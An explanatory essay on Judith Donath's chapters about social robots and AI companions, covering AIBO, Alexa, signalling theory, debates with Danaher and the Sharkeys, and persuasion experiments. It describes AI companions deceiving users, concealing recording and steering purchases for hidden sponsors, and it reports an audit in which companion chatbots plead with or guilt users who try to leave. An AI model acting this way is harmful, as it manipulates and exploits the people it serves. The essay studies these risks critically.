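# Judith Donath's "The Robot Dog Fetches for Whom?" and her Oxford Handbook chapter on artificial entities

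## The 2018 chapter and its argument

"The Robot Dog Fetches for Whom?" (2018) is a book chapter by Judith Donath about social robots, physical machines designed to interact with people as companions, pets or helpers. Donath argues that these robots, and voice assistants like Amazon's Alexa, win trust by imitating the signs that lead people to trust living creatures, and that the companies controlling them may use that trust for their own purposes. The chapter appears on pages 10 to 24 of *A Networked Self and Human Augmentics, Artificial Intelligence, Sentience*, edited by Zizi Papacharissi and published by Routledge. Donath cites it in her 2020 chapter "Ethical Issues in Our Relationship with Artificial Entities", in the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*.

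Donath founded and formerly directed the Sociable Media Group at the MIT Media Lab, according to a guest profile from the radio station KCRW. The group's biography describes her as a designer of online social spaces who draws on urban design, evolutionary biology and cognitive science, and who wrote *The Social Machine* (2014). Much of her work concerns how people signal who they are and how they deceive each other. On her website, she lists the robot-dog chapter among the papers related to a book in progress on technology, trust and deception.

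### The advertisement and AIBO

Donath begins with an advertisement for the asset manager OppenheimerFunds, headlined "Invest in a Beautiful World". It shows a boy in jeans and an orange sweatshirt sitting by a lake with his back to the viewer, next to a shiny metal dog about his size. The company's own history, *Oppenheimer 60th Anniversary*, dates the campaign to 2015 and presents it as a hopeful alternative to an industry preoccupied with fear. OppenheimerFunds' chief marketing officer, Marty Willis, spoke of having "anchored our message on optimism" in MediaPost's *MRM//McCann Makes A 'Beautiful World' For OppenheimerFunds*. A later advertisement on the same theme promised helpful robots in every household by 2025, according to MediaPost's *OppenheimerFunds Launches Comical Investment Ads*.

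Some viewers found the lakeside scene heartwarming, and others thought the dog looked like a weapon. Donath is uneasy because the picture doesn't show who programmed the dog, whether the boy is leading or following it, or whether it reports where they go and what the boy confides.

Donath uses AIBO, which Sony sold for well over $1,000, to show that people can love a robot dog. By her account, buyers in Japan bought an entire run of 3,000 in 17 seconds in 1999. Masahiro Fujita, AIBO's lead inventor, had proposed a pet partly because it was feasible, since nobody expects a dog to hold a conversation or do critical work. In *On activating human communications with pet-type robot AIBO*, Fujita (2004) described the design concept as increasing the robot's "lifelike" appearance.

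Most of that effect came from AIBO's behaviour. Its actions were triggered by a combination of internal "emotional states" and sensor input, a model borrowed from the study of animal behaviour. Owners could reinforce some habits, so each robot gradually acquired something like a personality. If you held out a hand, AIBO would probably offer a paw, but it might hesitate or ignore you, depending on its current state and its history. Sony's team also designed the timing of its responses, so that it reacted at once to a loud noise but paused before certain other responses, as though deliberating. They kept the body visibly mechanical, which avoided the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at things that are almost but not quite lifelike. It also lowered expectations, so that the lively movements would impress more.

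Many owners called their AIBO a family member, and some played with it for about an hour a day. Sony ended the line in 2006 and stopped supporting it in 2014. Private repairers then kept the robots running, eventually with parts from "deceased" ones. In 2015 a priest, Bungen Oi, held a funeral for nineteen AIBOs at the 450-year-old Kofuku-ji temple in Isumi, Japan. Each lay on the altar with a tag giving its home town and family. Some people who heard of the ceremonies found them touching, while others thought them silly or an insult to rites meant for beings that had once lived.

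### Caring for something that cannot feel

AIBO's owners grieved for their robots even though they knew they had bought machines. Donath explains this grief by starting from ordinary possessions. People get attached to dolls they have named, to cars and espresso machines that need coaxing, and to jeans that have worn to the shape of their bodies. AIBO offered all of this and also appeared to have a mind. *Artificial Pets*, Donath's earlier encyclopedia entry, traced the attachment to four features of the pet's behaviour: it seems to act on its own, depends on its owner, needs frequent attention and develops according to how the owner treats it. Looks mattered less than behaviour. The Tamagotchi, a plastic key-chain egg with a crude screen, inspired real mourning when it "died". Pets that existed only on a computer screen were never nearly as popular, and Donath pointed to two differences: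 they had no body, and their owners could switch them off.

Throughout the 2018 chapter, Donath assumes that robots do not feel. In a footnote, she leaves open whether machines might one day become conscious and claims only that robots of the time and the near future have no feelings or self-awareness, however well they imitate them.

The oldest objection to artificial companions rests on that assumption. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published ELIZA, a program that played a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's own words back into questions. He expected it to prove that human-like conversation is poor evidence of intelligence. Instead, people welcomed it as a therapist, and he was dismayed that they so readily accepted a listener that felt nothing. Donath restates the worry using a game of fetch. People seldom play fetch with each other, because it is not much fun, but they throw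 the ball for a dog because the dog loves it. She asks why anyone would throw it for a robot dog that loves nothing. She thinks the question matters beyond the game, because society works only as long as people care how others think and feel.

Sherry Turkle, a psychologist who has studied people's relationships with such machines, worries about how easy they are. A robot dog never soils the carpet, and AIBO owners who professed love for their pets also liked being able to turn them off before a holiday. The most pessimistic view is that people used to such convenience will lose patience with living companions. The philosopher Robert Sparrow had already gone further in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, calling it misguided and unethical to offer robot pets to lonely older people. He argued that most of the benefits depend on the owner mistaking the robot for a real animal, consciously or unconsciously.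 AIBO's owners understood well what they had bought, so applying his argument to them depends largely on the mistake being unconscious.

Donath presents the other side through the example of a child who ignores a family gathering to tend a Tamagotchi. One parent says to put it away, because the grandmother across the table is real and the toy is not. Another sees practice in looking after something and wants to encourage it. Donath has sympathy for the second parent. On this view, compassion is a habit that grows with use, so caring for a toy leaves no less compassion for the grandmother. Her evidence is indirect, because she cites research linking anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human-like thoughts and feelings in animals or things, to deeper concern for the environment. This doesn't show that a child who feeds a Tamagotchi becomes kinder to people. Fujita did report experiments in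 which AIBO helped people communicate with one another, though he was testing his own invention.

The temple funerals also look less strange beside *kuyō*, Japanese farewell rites at which people thank useful objects such as broken needles, worn instrument strings or old spectacles. But Donath distinguishes these objects from AIBO, whose engineers gave it a personality. Nobody designed a needle to seem alive, and any personality it has comes from the person who sewed with it. Seeing a mind in a needle takes imagination, whereas with a social robot it takes, in her words, "only passive acquiescence to this designed manipulation". Since the robot's designer chose to create the impression of a mind, it makes sense to ask for what purpose.

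### Why a wagging tail is evidence in a dog

Donath's answer depends on signalling theory, a body of work from biology and economics on why some signs are believable. She covers it in only a few lines in the 2018 chapter, but she had set it out at length in a draft chapter, *Signals, cues and meaning* (Donath, 2011). There she starts from the fact that people cannot directly see the qualities they most want to know about, such as whether someone will be a loyal friend. They rely on cues, perceivable features that point to something hidden. A signal is a cue that is intended, or has evolved, to communicate.

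Senders often gain by faking, so something has to hold deception in check, and for Donath that something is cost. Suppose a signaller gains an amount *b* from being believed. The signal stays reliable as long as it costs an honest signaller less than *b* and a dishonest one more than *b*. There are several ways to meet this condition:

- An elk's huge antlers are a reliable sign of strength because a weak elk cannot afford to carry them. The biologist Amotz Zahavi called this the handicap principle.
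- Scratch marks high on a tree show that a tiger is big, because a small one cannot reach. In Donath's *Notes on signaling theory* (2005) she remarks that people, unlike tigers, can always find a box to stand on.
- A police badge is cheap to copy, and the punishment for impersonating an officer keeps it honest. Donath (2007), in *Signaling Identity*, a synopsis of a planned book, gives this as a case where society imposes the cost from outside.

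Some biologists now reject Zahavi's view that a display must be a heavy burden even for an honest signaler. Their objection doesn't apply to Donath's condition, which requires only that cheating be a heavy burden.

A trust cue is an outward sign from which people infer good intentions, such as a steady gaze, a calm manner or a dog's wagging tail. In living beings, Donath writes, these cues have an "inherent connection to underlying cognitive and affective processes". A liar, for example, has to manage an inner conflict that may show in the face. The cues sometimes mislead, but they are informative because the creature that produces them also has the intentions. Robots lack this connection. A program controls the motor that moves a robot dog's tail, and the movement is no harder to produce when the program serves an advertiser than when it serves the owner. (Donath does not frame the 2018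 argument in terms of how hard cues are to produce, but her earlier account leads directly to this point.) A robot's trust cues are therefore not evidence that it is trustworthy.

Appearance also misleads people about what a robot can do. People talk freely in front of a dog, a cat or a baby because none of them can repeat what they hear, but a robot kitten can process speech and transmit everything it hears to strangers. Two identical robots might ask how you are feeling, one as part of a helpful therapeutic program and the other to find your weak points for a marketing firm or a government agency.

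Donath's theory suggests a possible remedy that she does not pursue in 2018. If punishment can deter people from wearing false police badges, then law or concern for reputation might deter makers from giving robots a misleadingly friendly manner. This would work only if someone detected the deception. In the 2011 draft, Donath describes harmless butterflies that copy the colours of poisonous ones. A bird that eats one learns from the taste that the colours can mislead, but a person may never find out that their robot has passed on a secret or influenced a purchase.

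### From innocent robots to robots that sell

Real pets can manipulate people too. Donath admits that she cannot resist her cat when he drops a toy at her desk. She cites the psychologist John Archer for the idea that people love animals as innocent dependents, but Archer (1996), in *Why do people love their pets?*, argued that pets manipulate human responses that evolved mainly for the bond between parent and child. For Donath, then, innocence must mean only that the animal's motives are simple and its own, as when her cat wants to play and no third party stands to gain.

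She calls AIBO innocent in the same way. It gave a false impression of sentience, but its makers built it for people to like and play with, not to extract secrets or sell anything.

Donath contrasts Alexa with AIBO, the robot dog. Alexa runs on a plain round speaker, but it has a warm female voice and what Donath regards as a personal presence in the home. It also takes orders for Amazon, and analysts at the time expected shopping to bring in more than sales of the device. While she was writing, Amazon announced a version with a camera that would advise people on their clothes. Amazon stores each request on its servers, along with the customer's searches and purchases. Someone who bought an AIBO owned the whole robot, but Donath writes, "You are not, however, Alexa's owner: Alexa has customers." The controller (the company or person who decides what the machine does and who receives its data)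 remains a party to the relationship after the sale.

Donath then asks how persuasive robots will be, how likely they are to try to sell us things and how extensively, and whether this is a problem.

On persuasion, she argues that people want to make a good impression on anything they see as having a mind, because a mind can judge them, and she cites several experiments in support. A companion can also persuade gradually, without a sales pitch, by showing its tastes in the way it introduces a news story or suggests a film. An owner who wants to please it may come to share those tastes. In a speculative scenario, she imagines three Alexas in one room that all favor the same political candidate. When you voice a doubt, they exchange a glance and then look at you, a bit disappointed.

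Donath argues on economic grounds that social robots will be used to sell things. Sony's AIBO had devoted owners, but it was so expensive to make that selling thousands did not make it profitable, and a new chief executive ended it when the company ran into financial trouble. Many other products are also wanted by people who won't pay enough to sustain them. In 1836 the French newspaper *La Presse* got around this problem by running paid advertisements, which let it cut its price and gain more readers and profit. Publishers and platforms have used the method ever since. Advertising looked like a side feature of the early web, and few people foresaw that it would grow into a system for tracking people from site to site and building detailed files on them. Donath expects social robots to develop in the same way, but to collect more intimate data and sell more persuasively.

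The history provides a motive and a precedent, but these are not enough to support a forecast. Sony cancelled AIBO and did not turn it into an advertising medium. An artificial companion that advertises also carries a risk that a newspaper does not. An owner who notices the sponsor may stop treating the machine as a friend, and the message would then lose the force that the friendship gave it. That risk would push whoever controls the companion towards the slow, unlabelled influence that Donath fears most.

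Donath does not answer the third question separately, but she gives her reasons throughout the chapter. The controller's goals are often not in the owner's interest, and the owner cannot see them. Researchers in the field tend to describe kinder purposes. The roboticist Cynthia Breazeal hoped for a technological "Jiminy Cricket" that would nudge people towards smarter decisions. Donath does not doubt the intention, but she points out that the same techniques can be used for other purposes.

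Donath does not want to give up on robots either. As a designer, she finds them fascinating to work on, and she thinks a persuasive companion could help people become who they want to be. She also sees promise in the habit of finding spirit in things, which can widen what people care about. Environmental groups in Japan are trying to revive Shinto customs of reverence for non-living things so that people will buy and discard less. She thinks all of this depends on knowing whose interests the robots serve.

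Donath ends by returning to the lake, where she first imagines the boy with a real dog. It is probably thinking about something like birds or snacks, and it is certainly not planning to tell him to buy a new bike or go to church more often. She then replaces it with a robot. The robot is handsome and expensive, and perhaps an ordinary family can afford it only because sponsors have paid part of the price in return for a way to reach the boy. It has collected a great deal of information about him, which it might send to an advertising network, its manufacturer or his parents. A robot dog built purely for company, as AIBO was, could wag its tail and chase the ball in exactly the same way, so the boy could not tell from its behaviour which kind he had.

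## What Donath added later, and how others have responded

In 2018 Donath asked whose interests a robot serves. In her 2020 chapter, "Ethical Issues in Our Relationship with Artificial Entities", she also considered what people owe the robot. She widened the subject from social robots to artificial entities, her term for any bot, robot or program built to interact as if it were sentient and autonomous, including chat programs with no body.

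### What people owe a machine that feels nothing

Donath bases moral duties on sentience, the capacity to feel, including pleasure and pain. A thing that feels nothing cannot be harmed in the way a dog can, so we have at most indirect duties to a robot. If kicking it is wrong, that is because of how the kicking affects people.

The robot ethicist Kate Darling had used indirect reasons of this kind to argue for legal protection. Renzullo's *Anthropomorphized AI as Capitalist Agents* (2019) describes Darling's proposal as a set of rules modelled on animal abuse laws. The proposal extends to robots the Kantian argument that people who treat animals inhumanely become inhumane themselves. Darling adds that cruelty to a lifelike machine may dull people's empathy for one another.

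Donath rejects the proposal because companies could exploit it. A robot's maker decides when it shows distress, whereas no company controls a real dog's pain in this way. A company could therefore program a device to "suffer" whenever its owner does not buy something, and a duty to spare robots from suffering would then become pressure to spend money.

The strength of this argument depends on the rule. A company would find it hard to exploit a ban on smashing lifelike robots, since owners could comply by leaving the robot alone. But animal protection laws often punish neglect too, and a company could easily exploit a duty to look after a robot. The Tamagotchi "died" if its owner ignored it, so a manufacturer would only have had to charge for its meals to profit from such a duty. Darling's supporters could therefore keep the ban on violence and drop any duty of care.

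They would still need evidence that the ban protects people. The philosophers Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, whose view Renzullo prefers to Darling's, argue that the comparison with animals leaves out suffering, and that there is no evidence that cruelty to robots carries over to humans. *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (2021), a literature review, lists Darling among those who expect protection to improve human character, but also lists writers who oppose protection because they expect it to damage society.

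Donath's earlier remarks lean towards Darling's view. In 2018 she observed that a discarded robot dog is no more aware of its fate than a discarded needle, and then asked whether we want to "inure people to that instinct for compassion". She also suggested that compassion grows with use, in which case cruelty to a machine might weaken it. Her 2020 objection shows only that a law is a risky way to deal with that worry, not that the worry is mistaken.

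### Can behaviour show that a robot cares?

All of this assumes we can tell a robot that feels from one that only seems to. Danaher (2020), in *Robot Betrayal*, thinks that for ethical purposes we should consider only behaviour. Under this view, which he calls "ethical behaviourism", if a robot consistently acts as though it cares about you, you are justified in treating its care as genuine.

Danaher's reason is that behaviour is the best evidence anyone has about another mind. He knows his feelings for his partner from the inside, but she has to judge them by what he says and does. He doubts that examining someone's brain would change that judgment. Some people with hydrocephalus lack much of the usual brain tissue yet behave like anyone else, and nobody thinks their feelings are fake. He does not claim that feelings are just behaviour. He also wants the behaviour to be rich and consistent,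 so painted eyes would not convince him that a robot can see.

Donath could reply with her point about the wagging tail. If engineers designed a robot to act tenderly to win people over, its owner would see the same behavior whether or not the robot felt anything. Watching it for longer would not help much, because the engineers can design it to keep acting that way.

Danaher expects users to detect a false friend by its inconsistency, when an affectionate robot sometimes acts against their interests. That would catch a clumsy manipulator, but Donath is concerned with slow influence. If a companion slightly favours one brand in its suggestions for years, there may be no single act for its owner to notice.

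### Kinds of deception

In her 2020 chapter, Donath sorts deceptions by motive into altruistic, selfish and malicious. An altruistic deception is meant to help the person deceived, as when a companion pretends to be concerned so that someone will take their medicine. She argues that even altruistic deception can violate autonomy, because it steers people without letting them judge the real reasons for themselves.

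Danaher sorts robot deception by what it is about:

- *External state deception* concerns the world. A diagnostic robot might exaggerate an illness to tempt a patient into unnecessary treatment.
- *Superficial state deception* suggests an ability or feeling that the robot lacks. AIBO's thoughtful pauses would be an example.
- *Hidden state deception* conceals an ability that the robot has. Danaher borrows the case of a robot that turns its eyes away while a concealed camera keeps recording.

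Because of his behaviourism, Danaher thinks superficial state deception is usually not deception at all. He judges hidden state deception most harshly and calls it betrayal. He draws on the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between "thin" relations, such as a market exchange, and "thick" ones, such as friendship, which rest on a shared history and carry duties of loyalty. A company that sells a robot as a friend invites a thick relation, so Danaher thinks it should have to accept those duties. It cannot excuse itself by saying that the robot was loyal to the company all along, because the user is the one who shared a life with the robot.

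In Edmond Rostand's play, Cyrano de Bergerac writes the love letters that the handsome Christian sends to Roxane, and she falls in love with a man who does not exist. Danaher wants people to ask of any robot, "whose motives do the robot's signals really serve?" This is close to the question in Donath's 2018 title.

Danaher and Donath still disagree about what the robot is. Danaher says it can be a genuine friend, and that only this explains why spying by a companion is worse than spying by a website. Donath considers an artificial entity "a medium, not a mind". In her view, it carries someone else's purposes, as a letter or a broadcast does, so people need to find out who controls it.

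Donath's view can also explain the special harm. Someone who loses their savings to a romance fraud has been betrayed by the person who wrote the letters, even though the letters themselves have no feelings. Similarly, a controller who uses a companion to win its owner's trust and then exploits that trust has wronged the owner directly. The duty of loyalty would then fall on the company. Danaher mentions a lawyer's fiduciary duty to a client as a legal model for this, though he notes that fiduciary duty currently covers only a narrow range of professional relationships.

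Donath concedes that a program's lack of a mind can sometimes be an advantage. She writes that virtual therapy may benefit from it, which softens the old objection to ELIZA. Her account of influence suggests a reason, since people may speak more freely when they have no one to impress. But if the program is a medium, other people may receive what the patient says. A patient who confides in it because it cannot judge has reason to ask whether an employer or an insurer will see the transcript.

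### Does deception require intent?

Donath holds that deception requires an intention to deceive. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, disagree because they focus on the person who ends up with the false belief. For example, some care homes give people with dementia baby dolls that were made as children's toys. The toymaker did not intend to mislead the residents, but some believe the dolls are real babies, try to feed them and give up their own beds so that the "baby" can sleep.

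They also point to animal mimicry. For example, butterflies like those in Donath's 2011 draft have colours that mislead birds, though the butterflies don't intend this. Donath could say that ethics needs a narrower concept than biology does, because butterflies can't be blamed for misleading birds.

Sharkey and Sharkey, however, hold developers and sellers partly responsible for any harmful deception they should have foreseen, even if it was unintended. If deception were defined by intent, a manufacturer could nearly always say that it only meant to entertain or comfort people, and critics would have to prove otherwise.

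Donath's later work makes her definition harder to defend. In 2023 she described companies learning from every conversation which phrases, tones and timings persuade people best. A system tuned on such data could develop a misleading manner that no employee had planned. Her question about control would still apply, since the company chose to optimise for persuasion. But the company might truthfully deny that it meant to create any particular false belief.

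The two sides also disagree about harmless illusions. Sharkey and Sharkey judge a deception by its effects on individuals and society, so they can accept a robot seal that comforts an anxious patient. They worry about relatives who visit less because the seal seems to be enough company, and about children who come to prefer a friend that always agrees with them. They admit that the risks to children are speculative, since no one could ethically raise children with only robots for friends. Donath is stricter because of her concern for autonomy. On her view, a deception can wrong someone even if it makes them happier.

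### Was AIBO innocent?

Donath called AIBO innocent because it had no ulterior motive, but it was a commercial product. By her own account, AIBO's inventors had to offer Sony's management something people would buy, and Fujita proposed a pet because it would suit both the managers and the researchers. A robot that seems fond of its owner is easier to sell, so AIBO's apparent affection served Sony's interests from the start. Attachment also made owners depend on Sony for spare parts.

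In Donath's defense, Sony's interest was in plain view. Buyers knew that the company wanted their money, and they had paid it before they grew attached to the robot. After that, AIBO's affection served no further purpose for Sony. In Danaher's terms, AIBO suggested feelings it lacked but hid no abilities. "Innocent" is still too generous a word for it. But Donath needs a contrast between a company that profits from selling a robot and one that keeps profiting from its influence over the owner, and that contrast still holds.

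### The assistant in your ear

Donath took the idea of continuing influence further in November 2023. Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, had asked experts how AI would change life by 2040. In her reply, Donath imagines an assistant that whispers in its user's ear all day.

At a party, it supplies the names of a half-forgotten acquaintance and their children, and suggests a remark when the conversation flags. It also helps with salary negotiations and family quarrels. People get used to pausing briefly before they speak to catch its prompts. Eventually, talking without it to anyone outside a close circle feels like "a social nakedness".

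She grants that this could do some good. Wealthy and powerful people have long had confidants to supply them with the right words, and assistants would make that help widely available. But a really good assistant would be expensive. A few people might pay for a certified independent one, while most would accept a cheap or free one with commercial sponsors. Employers might provide assistants that help staff concentrate while nudging them to work long hours and reject unions.

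The sponsors would influence what users say as well as what they buy. Donath calls such a user a "walking, talking human agent" of the sponsors. "The Robot Dog Fetches for Whom?" (2018) described a risk to the robot's owner. Her later argument extends the risk to everyone the owner talks to, who never chose the assistant and may not know it is there.

This also changes her argument about trust cues, because the cues are now genuine. If an assistant suggests the words your friend uses to recommend a product, and your friend has come to believe them, you can correctly see from their face that they are sincere, but you have no cue that a sponsor was involved.

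Donath calls it "inevitable" that some providers will sell this kind of influence. When she wrote, she thought false information and bias in AI programs came from their training data, and she expected deliberate steering to follow as the programs became easier to tune. She has identified a motive and a means, which makes it plausible that some company will try. Her larger claim, that most people will end up speaking for sponsors, also requires them to wear the device constantly, follow its prompts and not mind who pays for it.

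### Is it enough to tell people?

In 2018 Donath wrote that we need to know what our robot companions are thinking, and for whom. A disclosure rule seems like the natural remedy, and the legal scholar Frank Pasquale proposed one in *New Laws of Robotics* (2020). According to the C4E Journal, which publishes a companion bibliography to the Oxford Handbook, Pasquale would require AI always to indicate who created, controls and owns it.

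In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), computer scientists and legal scholars at the University of Manitoba, doubt that information can do so much. They compare living with a social robot to giving informed consent in medicine, where a patient must understand the facts as well as receive them, and then decide freely. Social robots interfere with both understanding and free choice. Their lifelike behaviour triggers social instincts that an explanation does not switch off, much as filmgoers care about characters they know are invented. Robots can also pressure people into decisions. In one experiment the paper cites, a robot urged people to continue a dull task, and nearly half obeyed although they knew they could stop at any time.

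The problem is clearer when the user is a child. Berzuk and colleagues discuss NAO, a small humanoid robot that researchers have used with an autistic child. The parents may have to accept the manufacturer's terms as they stand or go without the robot. The child may tell the robot secrets without understanding that it could pass them on to other people.

They also criticise Danaher for treating superficial states too lightly. If a robot seems more capable than it is, people may trust it too much and make bad decisions. This supports Donath's view that a hidden sales pitch gets its force from a show of friendliness.

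The argument in *Knowledge Isn't Power* doesn't show that disclosure is useless, though. Most of the paper's examples concern people who know they are dealing with a machine and respond socially anyway. Donath, by contrast, wants people to know who is behind the machine and what those people want. Someone might stay fond of a robot after learning that it has no feelings, yet become wary on learning that a drinks company pays for its conversation. The paper is theoretical, with no data of its own, and does not separate these two kinds of knowledge.

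Donath herself is not very hopeful about warnings. In the 2023 essay, she predicts that the threat to autonomy will not deter people, because it seems remote while the benefits, like impressing a date or losing weight, are concrete. Disclosure to the user would also not help the friend who hears the sponsored remark.

If warnings are weak, the alternative is to put duties on the companies. Berzuk and colleagues compare robot makers to bars. A bar profits from selling drink, which weakens customers' judgement, so Canadian law requires it to take steps to keep them safe. A company that profits when people lower their guard around a robot is in a similar position. Sharkey and Sharkey would go further and prohibit robots that care for children or vulnerable older people until the manufacturer shows that they improve wellbeing. They also suggest a law to stop robots that pose as friends from using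 personal data to push purchases. That law would address Donath's worry most directly, and it would not depend on the owner's vigilance.

### Who cites the two chapters

Few citations of Donath's chapters are confirmed, and the only one that can be named is her own, in the 2020 chapter. Danaher, Sharkey and Sharkey, and Berzuk and colleagues all write about robots that win trust under false pretences, but none of them cites her. Timing partly explains this for Danaher and for Sharkey and Sharkey, who finished their papers by the end of 2020 and had little or no chance to use the Handbook chapter. Berzuk and colleagues had several years to use it, and they do cite Darling, Danaher and the Sharkeys.

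The similarities therefore give no reason to think she influenced these writers. The worry about selling is older than her chapter. Sharkey and Sharkey credit it to the roboticist Matthias Scheutz, who warned in 2011 that companies could exploit people's bonds with robots to sell them products. Donath also shares a source with Berzuk and colleagues: the law professor Woodrow Hartzog's article "Unfair and Deceptive Robots". Donath cites it where she urges readers to prepare for robot advertising or prevent it, and Berzuk and colleagues cite it on children who tell robots secrets they would keep from an adult.

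## Experiments on whether artificial companions win trust and persuade

Donath's worry about sponsors matters only if artificial companions can change what people do. In 2018 she argued that they can, because people want to please a companion that seems to have a mind. She calls this desire "the basis of persuasion".

A program can also persuade by supplying facts, arguments and descriptions selected to suit whoever controls it. This can work on someone who feels nothing for the program, much as a one-sided brochure does. A test of Donath's claim therefore has to distinguish the two kinds of persuasion. If companions persuade because people wish to please them, their influence should grow as people become attached to them. If they persuade mainly by supplying information, an ordinary shopping assistant could be as persuasive as a beloved robot dog.

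### The studies Donath relied on

Sproull and colleagues (1996) asked people questions about themselves, supposedly for a career guidance survey. Some people read the questions as plain text on a screen, and others were asked by a computer with a human face and voice. According to Donath, people were more honest with the text and tried harder to make a good impression on the face. This supports the first step of her argument, that people manage their image in front of a humanlike program. It isn't evidence about persuasion, because the experiment compared only how people described themselves.

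The result also complicates Donath's prediction that robots will collect more intimate data than websites do, because people who present themselves more favorably to a face give it less accurate answers. A robot in the home would have to make up for this by observing what people do.

Ham and Midden (2014) tested persuasion more directly by studying whether a robot could get people to save energy. Donath cites their finding that social feedback, the mechanism she proposes, persuaded people better than factual feedback, even when it came from "a rather primitive robot". But most people already approve of saving energy, and a robot's social feedback may persuade them less when it is meant to get them to buy something.

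Donath's 2020 chapter added research on peer pressure from robots and on obedience to them. The kind of obedience studied in the dull-task experiment that Berzuk and colleagues cite doesn't require a wish to please. People may obey a robot they dislike if they assume the experimenter backs its instructions. Peer pressure is closer to Donath's scenario of three Alexas that favour the same candidate, though a group can also pressure people who have no particular affection for its members.

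These studies made it reasonable to expect that a machine with social cues could change people's behaviour during a laboratory visit. Donath's forecast went much further, to a companion that lives with someone for years and works for a sponsor. As she describes them, neither of the two studies she used in 2018 involved a purchase or an established relationship.

### Trusting an attentive robot dog

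People may treat a robot's friendly manner as evidence that its advice is good, though it isn't. Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (human-robot interaction), tested this with 80 students and a four-legged robot. Each student and the robot took turns searching an outdoor area for cubes that carried the key to a code. For half the students the robot searched well, and for the other half it found only one useful cube. The researchers also varied its manner. In the attentive version, it followed the student around, did a "happy dance" when the student found a useful cube, and lowered its head when the cube was useless. In the other version, it kept its distance and did not react.

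The students then solved nine visual puzzles. On each puzzle, the robot first stood next to the answer it recommended, which was wrong on five of them. Students whose robot had been attentive but bad at searching followed the wrong advice about as often as students whose robot had searched well. Students whose robot had been both inattentive and bad at searching followed it less often. The students' ratings of how far they could rely on the robot showed the same pattern more strongly.

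Manor and colleagues give no standardised effect size. Their test statistics imply that, setting aside what each factor explained separately, the interaction between competence and attentiveness accounted for about 6% of the variation in following wrong advice and about 15% in trust ratings. With 20 students per group, finding no difference between the attentive robot that failed and the competent robots is weak evidence that people trusted them equally. The contrast in following wrong advice was also right at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

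Still, the researchers had told every student that the robot was in training and might make mistakes. One student explained afterwards that the robot "made me feel that I could count on it", which fits Donath's view of trust cues. A hidden researcher was steering the robot, so its apparent interest in the student was the researcher's performance.

However, the experiment doesn't test the wish to please, since the students seem to have followed the robot because they thought it might know the answer. They also didn't feel especially close to it. The attentive robots averaged only 3.5 on a seven-point scale of emotional trust, and the inattentive ones averaged 2.4. The robot's attentiveness made its information more credible, which suggests that a friendly manner can help whoever controls a machine even if the user never grows fond of it.

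### Asking people to do it for the robot

Xu, van der Horst and colleagues (2025), in *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior*, tested a mechanism closer to Donath's. 135 people sat on a sofa and played a guessing game with Misty, a 36-centimetre robot with big eyes and a childlike voice. During a break after about ten minutes, the robot urged them to stand up and walk around. Half the participants heard that this would make the robot happy, and the others heard that research shows active breaks improve health.

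People who heard the personal appeal stood for an average of 207 of the 307 seconds timed, compared with 164 seconds for those who heard the health reasons. This is a fairly small effect (r = 0.21). In the first group, 25 of 68 people stood for the whole break, compared with 12 of 67 in the second. Nearly everyone in both groups stood up at some point, so the appeal mainly affected how long they stood.

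The robot also looked slightly worried during the personal appeal and neutral during the health message, so the words may not explain the whole effect. Attachment did not strengthen the personal appeal, which is a bigger problem for Donath. Among people who heard the health reasons, each extra point on a seven-point attachment scale was associated with about 35 more seconds of activity. Among people the robot asked to make it happy, attachment made almost no difference. Xu and colleagues suggest that a five-minute break was too short for the effect to appear. People may also have been acting out of courtesy, as they might towards a stranger's child, which would not require a bond with the robot. Since they rated their attachment after the break, activity could also have increased attachment in the health group, rather than the reverse.

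Earlier studies of relationship-based appeals had conflicting results. In one study that Xu and colleagues cite, players of a game were more likely to change their decisions when a robot said this would make it happy than when it used logical arguments. But in a previous study led by Xu, in which people only watched videos of a robot, relationship-based appeals produced weaker intentions to become active than health advice did, and viewers found them less appropriate. The newer experiment is a better guide to social robots because it put people in the same room as the robot after they had actually been sitting. Given the video study's different result, however, its findings may not apply to companions that exist only on a screen.

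Animal-like characters can also get people to act, even when the characters don't speak. In *Emotional Expression in Persuasion by Quadruped Virtual Agents*, Sumi and Osawa (2026) used a headset to show 16 students a virtual dog, cat and horse that appeared to be in the real room. One task tested whether the students would feed the animals. None fed the dog when it only barked, but between 50% and 62.5% fed the animals when they looked sad or needy, walked to the dish and glanced between the dish and the food.

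The gap is large, but the expressive animals were also much easier to understand. Only 19% of students realised that the barking dog wanted food, compared with 56% to 100% for the expressive animals. In a third task, the animals wanted the student to stop using a smartphone, and they had no object to walk to or point at with their gaze. Expressive behaviour made no significant difference there, which suggests that much of the gap came from clarity. With 16 participants, Sumi and Osawa could easily have missed a moderate effect, but their study can't separate sympathy for a hungry animal from understanding what it wants.

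They also found no consistent advantage in giving each species its own style of movement. A designer may therefore not need a faithful copy of a dog to get a response, which fits Donath's observation that the crude Tamagotchi could inspire devotion.

### Chatbots that plead with users to stay

Participants in the robot experiments had never met the robots before, but many people already use companion chatbots, which companies offer as friends, partners or confidants. Most of these chatbots now run on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and can hold open-ended conversations. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what companion chatbots do when a user tries to leave.

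The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. About 12% to 23% of conversations in each of three sets contained a farewell, and the share rose above half among some of the longest conversations. They then audited six popular apps and collected 200 of each app's replies to farewells. An LLM played the user for four exchanges before the researchers sent a stock goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now".

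Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one manipulative tactic, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Others included pleading, ignoring the goodbye, and describing the chatbot grabbing the user's arm. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellbeing app, produced no such replies, and including it lowers the overall rate to about 31%. The audit doesn't show whether any company intended these replies. An LLM could pick up clinginess from human writing, and Character.ai hosts characters that its users created.

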